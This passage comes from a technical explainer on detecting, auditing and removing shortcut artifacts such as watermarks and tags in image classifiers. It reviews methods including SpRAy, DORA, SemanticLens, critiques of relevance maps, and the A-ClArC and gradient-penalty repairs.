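where the upper sum runs over clusters and the lower one over maps. With more dimensions, the analysis looks for the directions that separate the clusters best. The class's score τ (tau) is the average of R over all the clusterings. Suppose four maps lie at 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the software splits them into two pairs. R is then 40.5. If they lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, R is only 2.

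The class "laptop" stood out in the ranking of ImageNet classes. Many of its training pictures show the same computer-generated laptop from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. The analysis also found the watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and the grey border around pictures of mountain bikes.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged whether each contained a likely shortcut. Within the top 20, a higher τ predicted well which classes contained one. Within the other two groups, where likely shortcuts were rare, it predicted this about as well as chance.

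They conclude that a large τ is "an excellent indicator" of Clever Hans behaviour, which seems too strong. The random classes are the fairest test of the ranking as a whole, since they can have any value of τ, and the ranking failed on them. With so few positive cases, that failure may be due to chance. The judgements were also subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. The ranking is still a sensible way to decide where to look first, but a low rank doesn't show that a class is free of shortcuts, because some of the lowest-ranked classes contained likely shortcuts too.

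A high score can also have a harmless cause. For "swimming trunks", the researchers removed each of 32 clusters in turn to see which contributed most to τ. The top two contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which the network should not need in order to recognise the trunks. This is a context shortcut, not an artifact. Someone who checked only the top cluster would have found nothing wrong.

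This case also showed that the choice of layer matters. Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to relevance scores inside the network as well as at the pixels. The laptop and mountain bike clusters separated best at the pixels, while the swimming trunks clusters separated best at an intermediate layer. Simple marks in a fixed place may be easiest to find in pixel relevance maps, and more variable features may be easiest to find deeper in the network.

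### A test with coloured digits

Anders and colleagues also tested τ on artifacts they added themselves. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, and in each version coloured 20% of the examples of one digit. They trained a network on each version and then tested it on digits all in that colour. A network that ignored colour should have scored close to the usual 98% to 99%.

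For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy on the coloured digits fell below 30% and τ was high, so SpRAy had found a shortcut that the network used. For 2 and 4, τ was close to zero, but the networks had barely learned the colour. SpRAy clearly missed the shortcut for 8, where τ was close to zero even though the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. For 1, τ was high although the colour misled the network comparatively little.

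The conditions favoured SpRAy because each network had only one artifact and the researchers asked for exactly two clusters. They also kept separate relevance scores for red, green and blue. Many heatmaps show only the sum of these scores, which could hide a shortcut based on colour.

### Why a backdoor detector misses artifacts

Researchers had already developed methods for finding images that an attacker has tampered with. One of them, the spectral signature method, takes the network's internal features a(x) for all the images with one label and finds the direction v in which they vary most. Each image's outlier score is its squared distance from the average ā along that direction:

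score(x) = [(a(x) − ā) · v]²

Anders and colleagues tried this method on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel patch that served as an artifact in one training set and as a backdoor in another.

| | Artifact | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images given the patch | 25% of aeroplanes | 10% of all images |
| Labels of those images | Unchanged | Changed to "aeroplane" |
| Accuracy on clean images | 49.1% | 46.6% |
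| AUC for finding patched images | About 0.5 | 1.0 |

A backdoor patch has to override everything else in a picture, so its presence was probably one of the largest differences among the images labelled "aeroplane". In the artifact set, other features, such as sky or runway in the background, may have produced more variation than the patch.

The comparison is uneven. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the artifact appeared in 1,250 images and the backdoor in about 5,000. The network may also have learned little about the patch in the artifact set, and if so, no method could have found it in the features. Even so, the experiment gives good reason not to treat a clean result from this backdoor detector as evidence that a dataset has no artifacts. It doesn't show that SpRAy would have done better, since the researchers tested SpRAy on other data.

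### Looking for unusual neurons

Bykov and Deb's group proposed DORA, a method that sorts a network's neurons instead of images and needs no training data. For each neuron in a layer, DORA generates several synthetic images that activate it as strongly as possible. It then treats two neurons as similar if they respond to the same synthetic images. A neuron that resembles few others is an outlier, and may detect something unrelated to the network's task.

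In ResNet18, a small network trained on ImageNet, DORA flagged six of the 512 neurons in one of the last layers. The synthetic images for neuron 154 contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test this, Bykov and colleagues added random Chinese characters to ordinary pictures. The neuron's activation separated these from the clean originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. The full network mostly classified the synthetic images for this neuron and its neighbours as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". This links the neurons to particular classes, which the test with added characters could not do alone.

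The method also found a neuron for Latin text in DenseNet121, but only after the researchers raised the number of flagged neurons from 10 to 35. When they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the neuron's AUC for detecting Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, so a medical classifier can keep a text detector it learned from ImageNet. This result doesn't show whether the classifier used the detector for diagnosis.

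Many outliers are harmless. In a version of CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, while the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. A person therefore has to interpret the synthetic images and build a test for each suspected artifact. Bykov and colleagues also note that DORA could miss an artifact that affects many neurons, because those neurons would not be unusual.

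### Splitting a decision into parts

SpRAy puts each picture into one group, even if the network used several kinds of evidence. A carton may have both a recognisable shape and a watermark. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* instead splits the relevance within each picture. Let a be the list of activations in one layer, and let c be a list of the same length that describes how much each activation counts towards the class score. The relevance of a subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions in the layer, is

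R_k = (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc)

where the matrix U_k picks out those directions. With activations of 3 and 1 and weights of 2 and −1, for example, the total relevance is 5. If each activation forms its own subspace, this splits into 6 and −1. The software searches for subspaces that capture distinct, strongly relevant parts of the decision. Directions in which the activations vary without affecting the output receive little attention.

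The researchers divided a layer of VGG-16 into four subspaces for the class "carton". One subspace produced heatmaps that were bright on the watermark's Chinese characters. Its relevance separated pictures in which the network relied on the watermark from other carton pictures with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters. The advantage is modest and was measured on one class with a known artifact. The researchers expect a larger one when a mark's position varies, which is plausible because a subspace can represent the mark's appearance as well as its position. Someone still has to look at a few examples for each subspace and recognise the watermark.

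Concept relevance propagation also produces several maps per picture. It restricts LRP's backward pass to selected channels, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains, so each map shows what those channels contributed. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) uses this to follow an artifact from one class to others. A person must first identify a channel that responds to the artifact. The software then automatically retrieves pictures from other classes in which the same channel is relevant. According to later work by some of the same researchers, such methods had exposed watermark neurons "more or less by chance".

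Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, made that first discovery more systematic. They recorded the relevance of every neuron in a layer for each training picture of a class, then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to group the pictures by these values. The centre of each group is a prototype, which represents one typical way the network recognises the class. Some prototypes for ImageNet classes such as "milk can" relied on neurons that respond to blur, because those classes contained many low-resolution pictures.

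The software can also compare a new picture with the prototypes and warn if the network is using an unusual combination of features. This won't catch a common artifact. If enough training pictures are blurred, for example, blur gets its own prototype and a blurred picture looks normal. A person has to inspect the prototypes to find such artifacts, but checking a handful per class is much less work than checking hundreds of maps.

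### Labelling neurons automatically

A more recent approach uses a second model to describe a classifier's neurons. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collected about 30 pictures that strongly activate each neuron and cropped them to the relevant part. They passed the crops through a version of CLIP and averaged the results into one list of numbers per neuron. CLIP represents text in the same way, so they could compare a neuron directly with a word. When they searched a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for "watermark", they found neurons that respond to watermarks and other overlaid text.

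SemanticLens can also label neurons automatically from a list of words, but the list limits what it finds. For the class "ox", several important neurons matched none of the words. This narrowed the search to a few neurons, and when the researchers looked at the pictures that activated them, they found Indian people, palm trees and a watermark. The watermark neuron also mattered for "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe", which was also among the classes sensitive to Chinese characters.

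For a melanoma classifier, the labels came from earlier research on skin images and included rulers, plasters, hairs and ink. The software found neurons for a scale bar and for blue plasters. Plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers leaned slightly towards "melanoma". These results are useful for checking a particular model, but they confirm what people already suspected. The paper describes the method as "operating without human input", which fits the labelling step better than the whole process, because people decide which labels count as valid evidence.

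Finding a neuron doesn't show how much it affects the classifier. The researchers generated pictures containing an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, but no ox. Each cue alone had a weak effect, and the network's "ox" scores still separated these pictures from pictures of real oxen with AUCs above 0.98. The effect was stronger when all three appeared together, with the AUC falling to 0.91 and "ox" among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The test did not include the watermark.

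Vision transformers are harder to examine in this way. Concept relevance propagation was not yet available for them, so the researchers cropped the pictures using a rougher map of where each neuron was active. Transformer neurons also tended to respond to several unrelated things, which makes a single label misleading. Faint traces are a problem for all these methods, because a person who can recognise a watermark or blur in a group of examples would probably see nothing wrong with a group that shared only a JPEG setting. Comparing the group's file records with those of the rest of the class might reveal the shared setting.

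## Whether relevance maps show that a model relies on an artifact

Most methods for finding unknown artifacts start from relevance maps, so they depend on the maps being accurate. An accurate map highlights an artifact if and only if the model relies on it. Researchers often check only that the map highlights the artifact for a model they already suspect of relying on it. To check that the map doesn't highlight the artifact when a model ignores it, they need a comparison model that has not learned the shortcut.

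### One watermark in three training sets

Clark and colleagues trained comparison models of this kind in their experiment with watermarked cats and dogs. One group of small convolutional networks learned from mostly watermarked dogs, a second from clean pictures, and a third from pictures with the watermark on half of each class. The table gives each group's average AUROC on test pictures prepared in the same three ways.

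| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Only the networks in the top row had learned the shortcut. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class did about equally well on all three test sets.

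The researchers then computed relevance maps for every test picture, with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods. Two were the epsilon and alpha-beta rules of LRP. Integrated Gradients gradually changes a reference image, usually a black one, into the picture. It multiplies each pixel's total change by the model's average sensitivity to that pixel during the process. Gradient SHAP is a related method that adds random noise, and Deconvolution passes only positive signals back through the network.

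They took the absolute value of every pixel score, ignoring whether the pixel counted for or against a class, and calculated the relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average importance of a watermark pixel / average importance of a pixel in the whole picture

The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total importance. The table shows the average RIW for watermarked pictures of cats.

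| Method | Watermark linked to dogs in training | On half of each class | Never in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (uses no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The highest values belong to networks trained without watermarks, rather than to those that had learned the shortcut, so the maps do not mainly reflect the shortcut. A simple edge filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and uses no information from any network, highlights the watermark about as strongly as most of the methods do. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

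Clark and colleagues summarise this with R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the training data linked the watermark to dogs or spread it evenly explained only 2% to 3%.

The 3% figure makes the maps look somewhat worse than they are, because the calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the watermark's presence accounts for most of the variation. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply a figure of roughly 10% to 20% for four of the five methods. The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but far too little to recognise it from a single map.

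The high relevance values for networks trained on images without watermarks are also not simply errors, because the unfamiliar mark did affect their output. A relevance map can correctly show that some pixels influenced a decision, but this does not prove that the model learned to associate those pixels with a class.

### The same picture with inverted numbers

The researchers also trained networks on pictures in which 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. This changes how the computer stores a picture but not what the picture shows. The networks' AUROCs were nearly the same as before, but the maps changed a great deal. Adding the watermark now made the area less important with Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, though it still made the area more important with Deconvolution and LRP's alpha-beta rule.

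Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 2 to a bright watermark pixel with the value 0.9, so the pixel contributes 1.8 to the score. If the pixel values are inverted, so that x becomes 1 − x, this pixel's value is 0.1. A second model can produce the same score for every picture by using a weight of −2 and a constant that is larger by 2, but the pixel now contributes −0.2. A map based on these contributions is bright on the watermark for the first model and nearly dark there for the second.

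A second experiment used the lightness of the whole picture instead of a watermark. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on them had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in darkened and brightened pictures only for networks that had learned to use it.

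These results come from one type of small network, two tasks and default settings. Other settings might produce better maps, but Clark and colleagues point out that choosing them usually requires knowing which pixels should be bright, and someone looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know this.

### Features that cancel noise

Even a map that perfectly describes a model's calculation can highlight an artifact that is not a shortcut. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the class but that a good model uses to cancel noise in other features. Suppose a model sees only two pixels, one on the animal and one in the background. Without a watermark, the animal pixel is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the background pixel is 0. A watermark, equally common in both classes, adds 3 to both pixels.

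| Picture | Animal pixel | Background pixel | Animal minus background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dog with watermark | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat with watermark | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If all four kinds of picture are equally common, a model that applies a threshold to the animal pixel alone can get at most 75% of them right, while one that subtracts the background pixel from it gets them all right. For the watermarked dog, the second model's relevance scores are 4 for the animal pixel and −3 for the background pixel, so the background looks important although it is the same for dogs and cats.

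*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that, for linear models, the importance scores from gradient-based methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights, so these methods assign importance to any suppressor with a nonzero weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives similar results for several other methods and warns that common tests of "faithfulness" have the same problem. These tests delete the features that a map ranks highest and give the map a better score if the model then performs worse. In the example, deleting the background pixel lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a map would score better for highlighting it.

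A developer who saw the bright background pixel and forced the model to ignore it would make the model worse. An insertion test would prevent this mistake, because adding the watermark to a clean picture would leave the model's score unchanged.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a method called PatternLocal. It approximates the model near one picture with a linear model, then converts the linear model's weights into a measure of how each feature varies with the output. In the example, the background pixel doesn't vary with the output, so it would receive no importance. After extensive tuning, PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark of artificial images. This is promising, but those images are much simpler than photographs with watermarks.

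### Known and unknown artifacts

Two studies led by Julius Adebayo tested whether maps help people to find a faulty model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues placed all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. These backgrounds are a context shortcut rather than an artifact, but they still test whether maps can expose a faulty model. When shown only the backgrounds, the network classified 97% of them correctly. Maps from 15 attribution methods generally highlighted the backgrounds.

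The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With two of the three methods tested, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the expected part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway.

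Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used marks much closer to real artifacts. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, linking one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the mark to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the linked class. They considered a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every mark and class.

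The researchers compared each relevance map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. All the images in this comparison contained the tag. The researchers' similarity score is 1 for identical maps, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
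| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the maps from the two kinds of network were almost impossible to tell apart, and with the plain gradient method the normal network's maps matched the ideal slightly better. These false alarms are harder to justify than those in the cat and dog experiment, because adding the tag rarely changed a normal network's prediction to the linked class.

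None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew about it. Someone who doesn't know about an artifact may also happen to look only at pictures without it. The researchers concluded that maps of such pictures would not alert anyone to the tag or the stripes.

A test based on concept activation vectors was less prone to false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes if someone supplied examples of them, but it also missed the blur.

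In the accompanying study, 200 participants rated models on the same 1-to-5 scale. The researchers warned some participants about possible artifacts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
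| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had received a warning and saw the concept test rejected the faulty model. Those who saw the relevance maps rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, but their rating of 3 meant they were undecided, and a warning did not lower it.

### Replies in defence of the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the 2022 study's similarity scores as hard to interpret. In their own simple test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965, while a perfect map scored 1. They proposed training a second classifier to predict whether a map came from a faulty model. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple artificial shapes and kept 30 of each for testing. If the second classifier's accuracy were 50%, that would mean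 the maps contained no useful information.

With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was between 72% and 83% on one set of shapes and between 99% and 100% on the other. On the second set, it was at least 98% even for pictures that had no artifact and came from unrelated classes, where people could see nothing suspicious in the maps. These results refute the idea that maps are independent of the model. They are weaker evidence that maps can reveal unknown artifacts, because the second classifier had learned from other networks with the same artifact. A developer who has only one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it would not have such examples.

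Another defence concerns the absolute values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that networks with random weights produce maps much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, replied that the similarity came partly from ignoring the signs. When they kept the signs of Integrated Gradients scores on handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets of maps fell to zero. Without signs, it stayed at about 0.4 even after they left out the black pixels, because the method multiplies both maps by the same picture. (Adebayo and colleagues say that a later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, addresses these concerns.)

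The same objection applies to Clark and colleagues, who also discarded the signs. In the two-pixel example, the watermark on the dog raises the animal pixel's relevance by 3 and lowers the background pixel's by 3. Total relevance therefore increases by 6 in absolute values but does not change when the signs are kept. A watermark that served as a shortcut to "dog" should have a positive signed total for that class, so signed totals might separate a shortcut from a suppressor much better than RIW does. The code for the cat and dog experiment is public, so someone could test this, but nobody appears to have published such a test or any other direct reply to the 2026 paper.

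The choice of attribution method also matters. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and one combination of LRP rules hardly changed. The upper layers determine how features count towards each class, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't show that a tag counts towards "horse". Maps from other methods did change, so this result isn't a reason to reject all attribution methods.

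No relevance-map method seems to be a safe default for current models. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 network designs and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformer. It also cites work showing that each LRP rule has an implicit reference, like the black image in Integrated Gradients, and that changing this reference can change which evidence the map highlights.

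Comparing maps from several models may be more useful than improving the map of one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) divides each picture into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over a whole test set. It then compares the rankings from three models: the one under suspicion, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut. The resulting measure varied with how strongly the shortcut predicted the class in training. This is the best recent evidence in favour of maps, since an area that is bright only because it stands out should also be bright for the balanced model. However, the shortcut tested was a person's sex, not a visible mark, and the method requires each picture to be labelled for the shortcut.

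Other tests vary how often an artificial mark appears in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of dog pictures, then put it on pictures of ships. A method that traces errors back to parts of the training pictures gave the patch more of the importance as more dog pictures contained it. Some of that growth may have occurred because more training pictures had a patch to highlight. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a similar test, with coloured blocks on 0% to 100% of the training pictures. As the network comes to rely on the blocks, a good method should give less importance to real features, such as parts of a face. This is a fairer test than examining a single faulty network, because the importance has to change with the network's reliance on the blocks.

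These criticisms do not undermine the horse case, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the model relied on the tag by removing it from some pictures and adding it to others. Clark and colleagues leave out those edits and describe the case as a bright map that coincided with a correlation in the data. They are right that the map alone would not have been enough evidence.

### How to audit a suspected artifact

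A reasonable audit starts with relevance maps but relies on them as little as possible. The auditor computes them for pictures that contain the suspected mark and for the class it accompanies, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend, and keeps the positive and negative signs of the relevance values. A bright area that appears with several methods is worth investigating. A dark area doesn't rule out reliance on an artifact, because blur or compression may affect the whole picture. Applying an edge filter to the same pictures will show how much of the brightness to expect from edges alone.

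The next step is to form a testable hypothesis from the map, such as "this tag raises the score for 'horse'". Counting how often the tag appears in each class of the training data shows whether the model could have learned this. If the tag is equally common in every class, it is more likely to be a suppressor or just a conspicuous object.

Inserting and removing the mark then tests whether it changes this model's output. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. In the first table, networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when it appeared mostly on dogs than when it appeared equally on both classes. The unfamiliar mark therefore seems to have made them more likely, on average, to answer "cat", although the effect varied between networks. An auditor who measured only the size of the change could mistake this for a learned association.

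Edited pictures can mislead in other ways. A pasted tag may have sharper edges than a real one or cover part of the object. The grey or blurred patch that replaces a removed tag can itself act as evidence for some class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that such replacements interfere with model debugging, and that vision transformers are less affected because they allow a more natural way to leave out part of a picture. As controls for any model, the auditor can insert a neutral mark of the same size and brightness as the tag, and apply the removal procedure to a part of the picture that has no tag. If these edits change the output as much as adding or removing the tag does, the test has not isolated the artifact.

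An auditor can avoid these problems by collecting unedited test pictures in which the mark, and preferably each source, is equally common in every class, then comparing accuracy with and without the mark. This comparison measures how much the shortcut affects accuracy in practice, which editing a few pictures can't do. But as with the tagged and untagged horses, it is weaker evidence about the cause than an edit.

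The last check is to repeat the tests on a comparison model. When Clark and colleagues added the watermark to half of the pictures in each class, AUROC fell by 0.073 for the networks that had learned the shortcut, by 0.027 for those trained without watermarks, and by 0.007 for those trained with watermarks equally common in both classes. The shortcut therefore probably accounts for between 0.047 and 0.067 of the fall, and general disturbance for the rest. The networks trained on balanced watermarks are arguably the better comparison, because their training included the mark and lacked only its link to the class.

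Training a comparison model is easy for a small classifier but rarely possible for a large pretrained encoder. A developer can retrain the final layer on data without the artifact, but the original and retrained models will still share whatever the encoder learned about the mark during pretraining. If both models respond to the mark in the same way, the shortcut may come from the encoder, or the mark may disturb both models equally. The neutral mark from the insertion test is the best available way to distinguish between these two explanations.

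## Removing an artifact by changing the data and retraining

Once an audit has confirmed a shortcut, the most direct repair is to change the training images so that the artifact no longer predicts the class, then retrain the model.

### Deleting, cropping and painting over

The simplest change is to delete every picture that carries the mark. In the earlier example of 20,000 images, this would remove 200 of the 1,000 horses, and the model would lose anything else it could have learned from them. Anders and colleagues also mention that if most of the pictures carry the mark, a developer can instead delete the ones that don't.

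The harm from deleting images that contain an artifact depends on which class loses them. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used skin images from the ISIC archive, where about half of the 19,372 benign lesions and none of the 2,282 malignant ones had a coloured patch beside them. Deleting the images with patches removed roughly 9,700 benign examples. A network trained on the rest still did slightly better on lesions without patches than one trained on everything, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.87. Benign images had outnumbered malignant ones by more than eight to one, so many were left for training. Losing half of the malignant images would probably have hurt more.

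Deletion also has to be thorough. If the developer finds and deletes only 90% of the tagged images in the horse example, 20 tagged horses and about two other tagged images remain. About 91% of the tagged images still show horses, so the tag predicts horses as well as before, although the model has fewer examples to learn it from.

Cropping keeps the pictures but works only for marks near the edge. It would remove the horse photographer's tag, but not the Chinese characters across the cartons. The developer should crop every picture the same way, since cropping only the marked ones would leave their objects larger in the frame, which could become a new cue.

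Painting over the mark has a similar problem. If 200 horse images and 19 others had a tag, the same images now have a painted patch, which predicts "horse" just as well. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) put watermarks on handwritten sixes and tried several ways of removing them. Blanking out pixels or small blocks left grey areas with sharp edges. For two of the three watermarks, networks retrained on images with blanked blocks did no better than the original networks. A more realistic fill would leave a fainter trace, but a network could perhaps still learn it.

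The most reliable repair is to collect real pictures that show the class without the artifact or the artifact without the class. If a photographer's tag appears on the horse pictures in a dataset, for example, these could be horse pictures by other photographers or that photographer's tagged pictures of other subjects. Such pictures contain no editing traces, but they may be expensive or impossible to find, especially when a hospital or shop supplies only one class.

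### Adding the mark to every class

A developer who paints over the mark could put similar patches on the other classes, so that the patch no longer predicts anything. But the developer could then just as well add the mark itself. Anders and colleagues call this approach augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC). They copy the mark m from an affected picture and make a transparency mask α, which is 0 wherever there is no mark and up to 1 where the mark is opaque. They then blend the mark into a clean picture x:

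h(x) = (1 − α) · x + α · m

For example, if a pixel's brightness is 0.6, the mark's brightness is 0.9 and α is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.675. The software adds the mark to a set share of the training pictures without changing their labels, and the trained model continues training on them.

The table shows what this does in the horse example, where 5% of all images show horses.

| Training data | Horses with tag | Other images with tag | Share of tagged images showing horses |
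| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 200 of 1,000 | 19 of 19,000 | 91% |
| Tag added to other images until 20% have it | 200 of 1,000 | 3,800 of 19,000 | 5% |
| Tag added to a random 20% of untagged images in every class | 360 of 1,000 | 3,815 of 19,000 | 8.6% |
| Tag added to a random 50% of untagged images in every class | 600 of 1,000 | 9,510 of 19,000 | 5.9% |

In the second row, a tagged image is no more likely to show a horse than any other image, so the tag doesn't help a classifier identify horses. Adding tags to every class at the same rate is simpler because it doesn't require counting the existing tags, but it leaves a weak correlation between the tag and horses. A higher rate weakens this correlation further but covers part of more images.

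Continued training on changed data can remove a shortcut that a model has already learned. In the two-dimensional example with the tilted line, Anders and colleagues shifted some points of the second group to the right as well, and the line returned almost to its original position. They did the same for networks that had learned to recognise a digit by its colour, some of which were about 10% accurate when every test digit had that colour. After further training with 20% of every class coloured, all of the networks classified coloured digits nearly as accurately as ordinary ones, at about 99%.

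### Results on ImageNet

Anders and colleagues then tried A-ClArC on marks that occur naturally in ImageNet. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on 100 of the 1,000 classes, adding one mark to 20% or 50% of the pictures. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same network on unmodified pictures. They tested each pair of networks on the original validation images and on copies that all had the mark.

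The method clearly helped with two marks: the Chinese characters from the carton class and a pattern of puzzle pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle". With the characters on every validation image, the repaired network was significantly more accurate than the comparison network. With the puzzle pattern, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network still classified about half of the images correctly. On the original images, the repaired networks were as accurate as the comparison networks.

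Accuracy improved little or not at all for the Alibaba mark, the garbage truck watermark or the small rounded corners found in only a few pictures of stoles. All three had little effect on the comparison network to begin with, so there was little accuracy to recover. Relevance on the garbage truck watermark did fall during the repair, so the method may have reduced a reliance that this test doesn't measure.

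The jigsaw result is less successful than it seems because, as Anders and colleagues note, the puzzle pattern is the only feature that identifies the class in many of its pictures. A network that ignores the pattern may no longer distinguish a jigsaw of a panda from a photograph of one. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this, because failing completely on one class in 100 lowers it by at most one percentage point. Developers should check accuracy on the affected class separately before making a model ignore a feature.

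The carton result is more convincing because a carton is recognisable without any text. But the repaired network was also trained on objects partly covered by these characters, so some of its gain may come from being better at classifying partly covered objects. Fine-tuning a third network on images with neutral text in the same place would have separated the two effects.

A-ClArC works only on artifacts that someone can cut out and paste, which excludes many. Anders and colleagues also developed versions that represent the artifact as a concept activation vector inside the network.

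### Penalising the relevance map

Another approach leaves the pictures unchanged and adds a penalty to training whenever the model relies on the wrong pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Someone first marks the pixels that should not matter. For picture n and pixel d, the mask A_nd is 1 if the pixel should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

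L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log ŷ_nk + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d [A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd (Σ_k log ŷ_nk)]² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 for the correct class k and ŷ_nk is the model's probability for that class. The second term penalises gradients on the marked pixels, and the third discourages large values of the model's parameters θ. The method doesn't reward large gradients on the object, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

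Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of grey depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as that kind of network achieved on digits without squares.

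The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose because validation images usually contain the same artifact, so a model that uses it scores better on them. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their experiment, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

Only some of the images need masks. On a set of tiny artificial images, about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data, were enough to make the network switch to a different rule. When every training step included some of the masked images, only 50 masks were enough.

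The researchers also proposed a version for unknown artifacts, which trains a series of models, each penalised for using the pixels that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then chooses among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares, but a later one began to use the squares again.

### Penalties on real skin images

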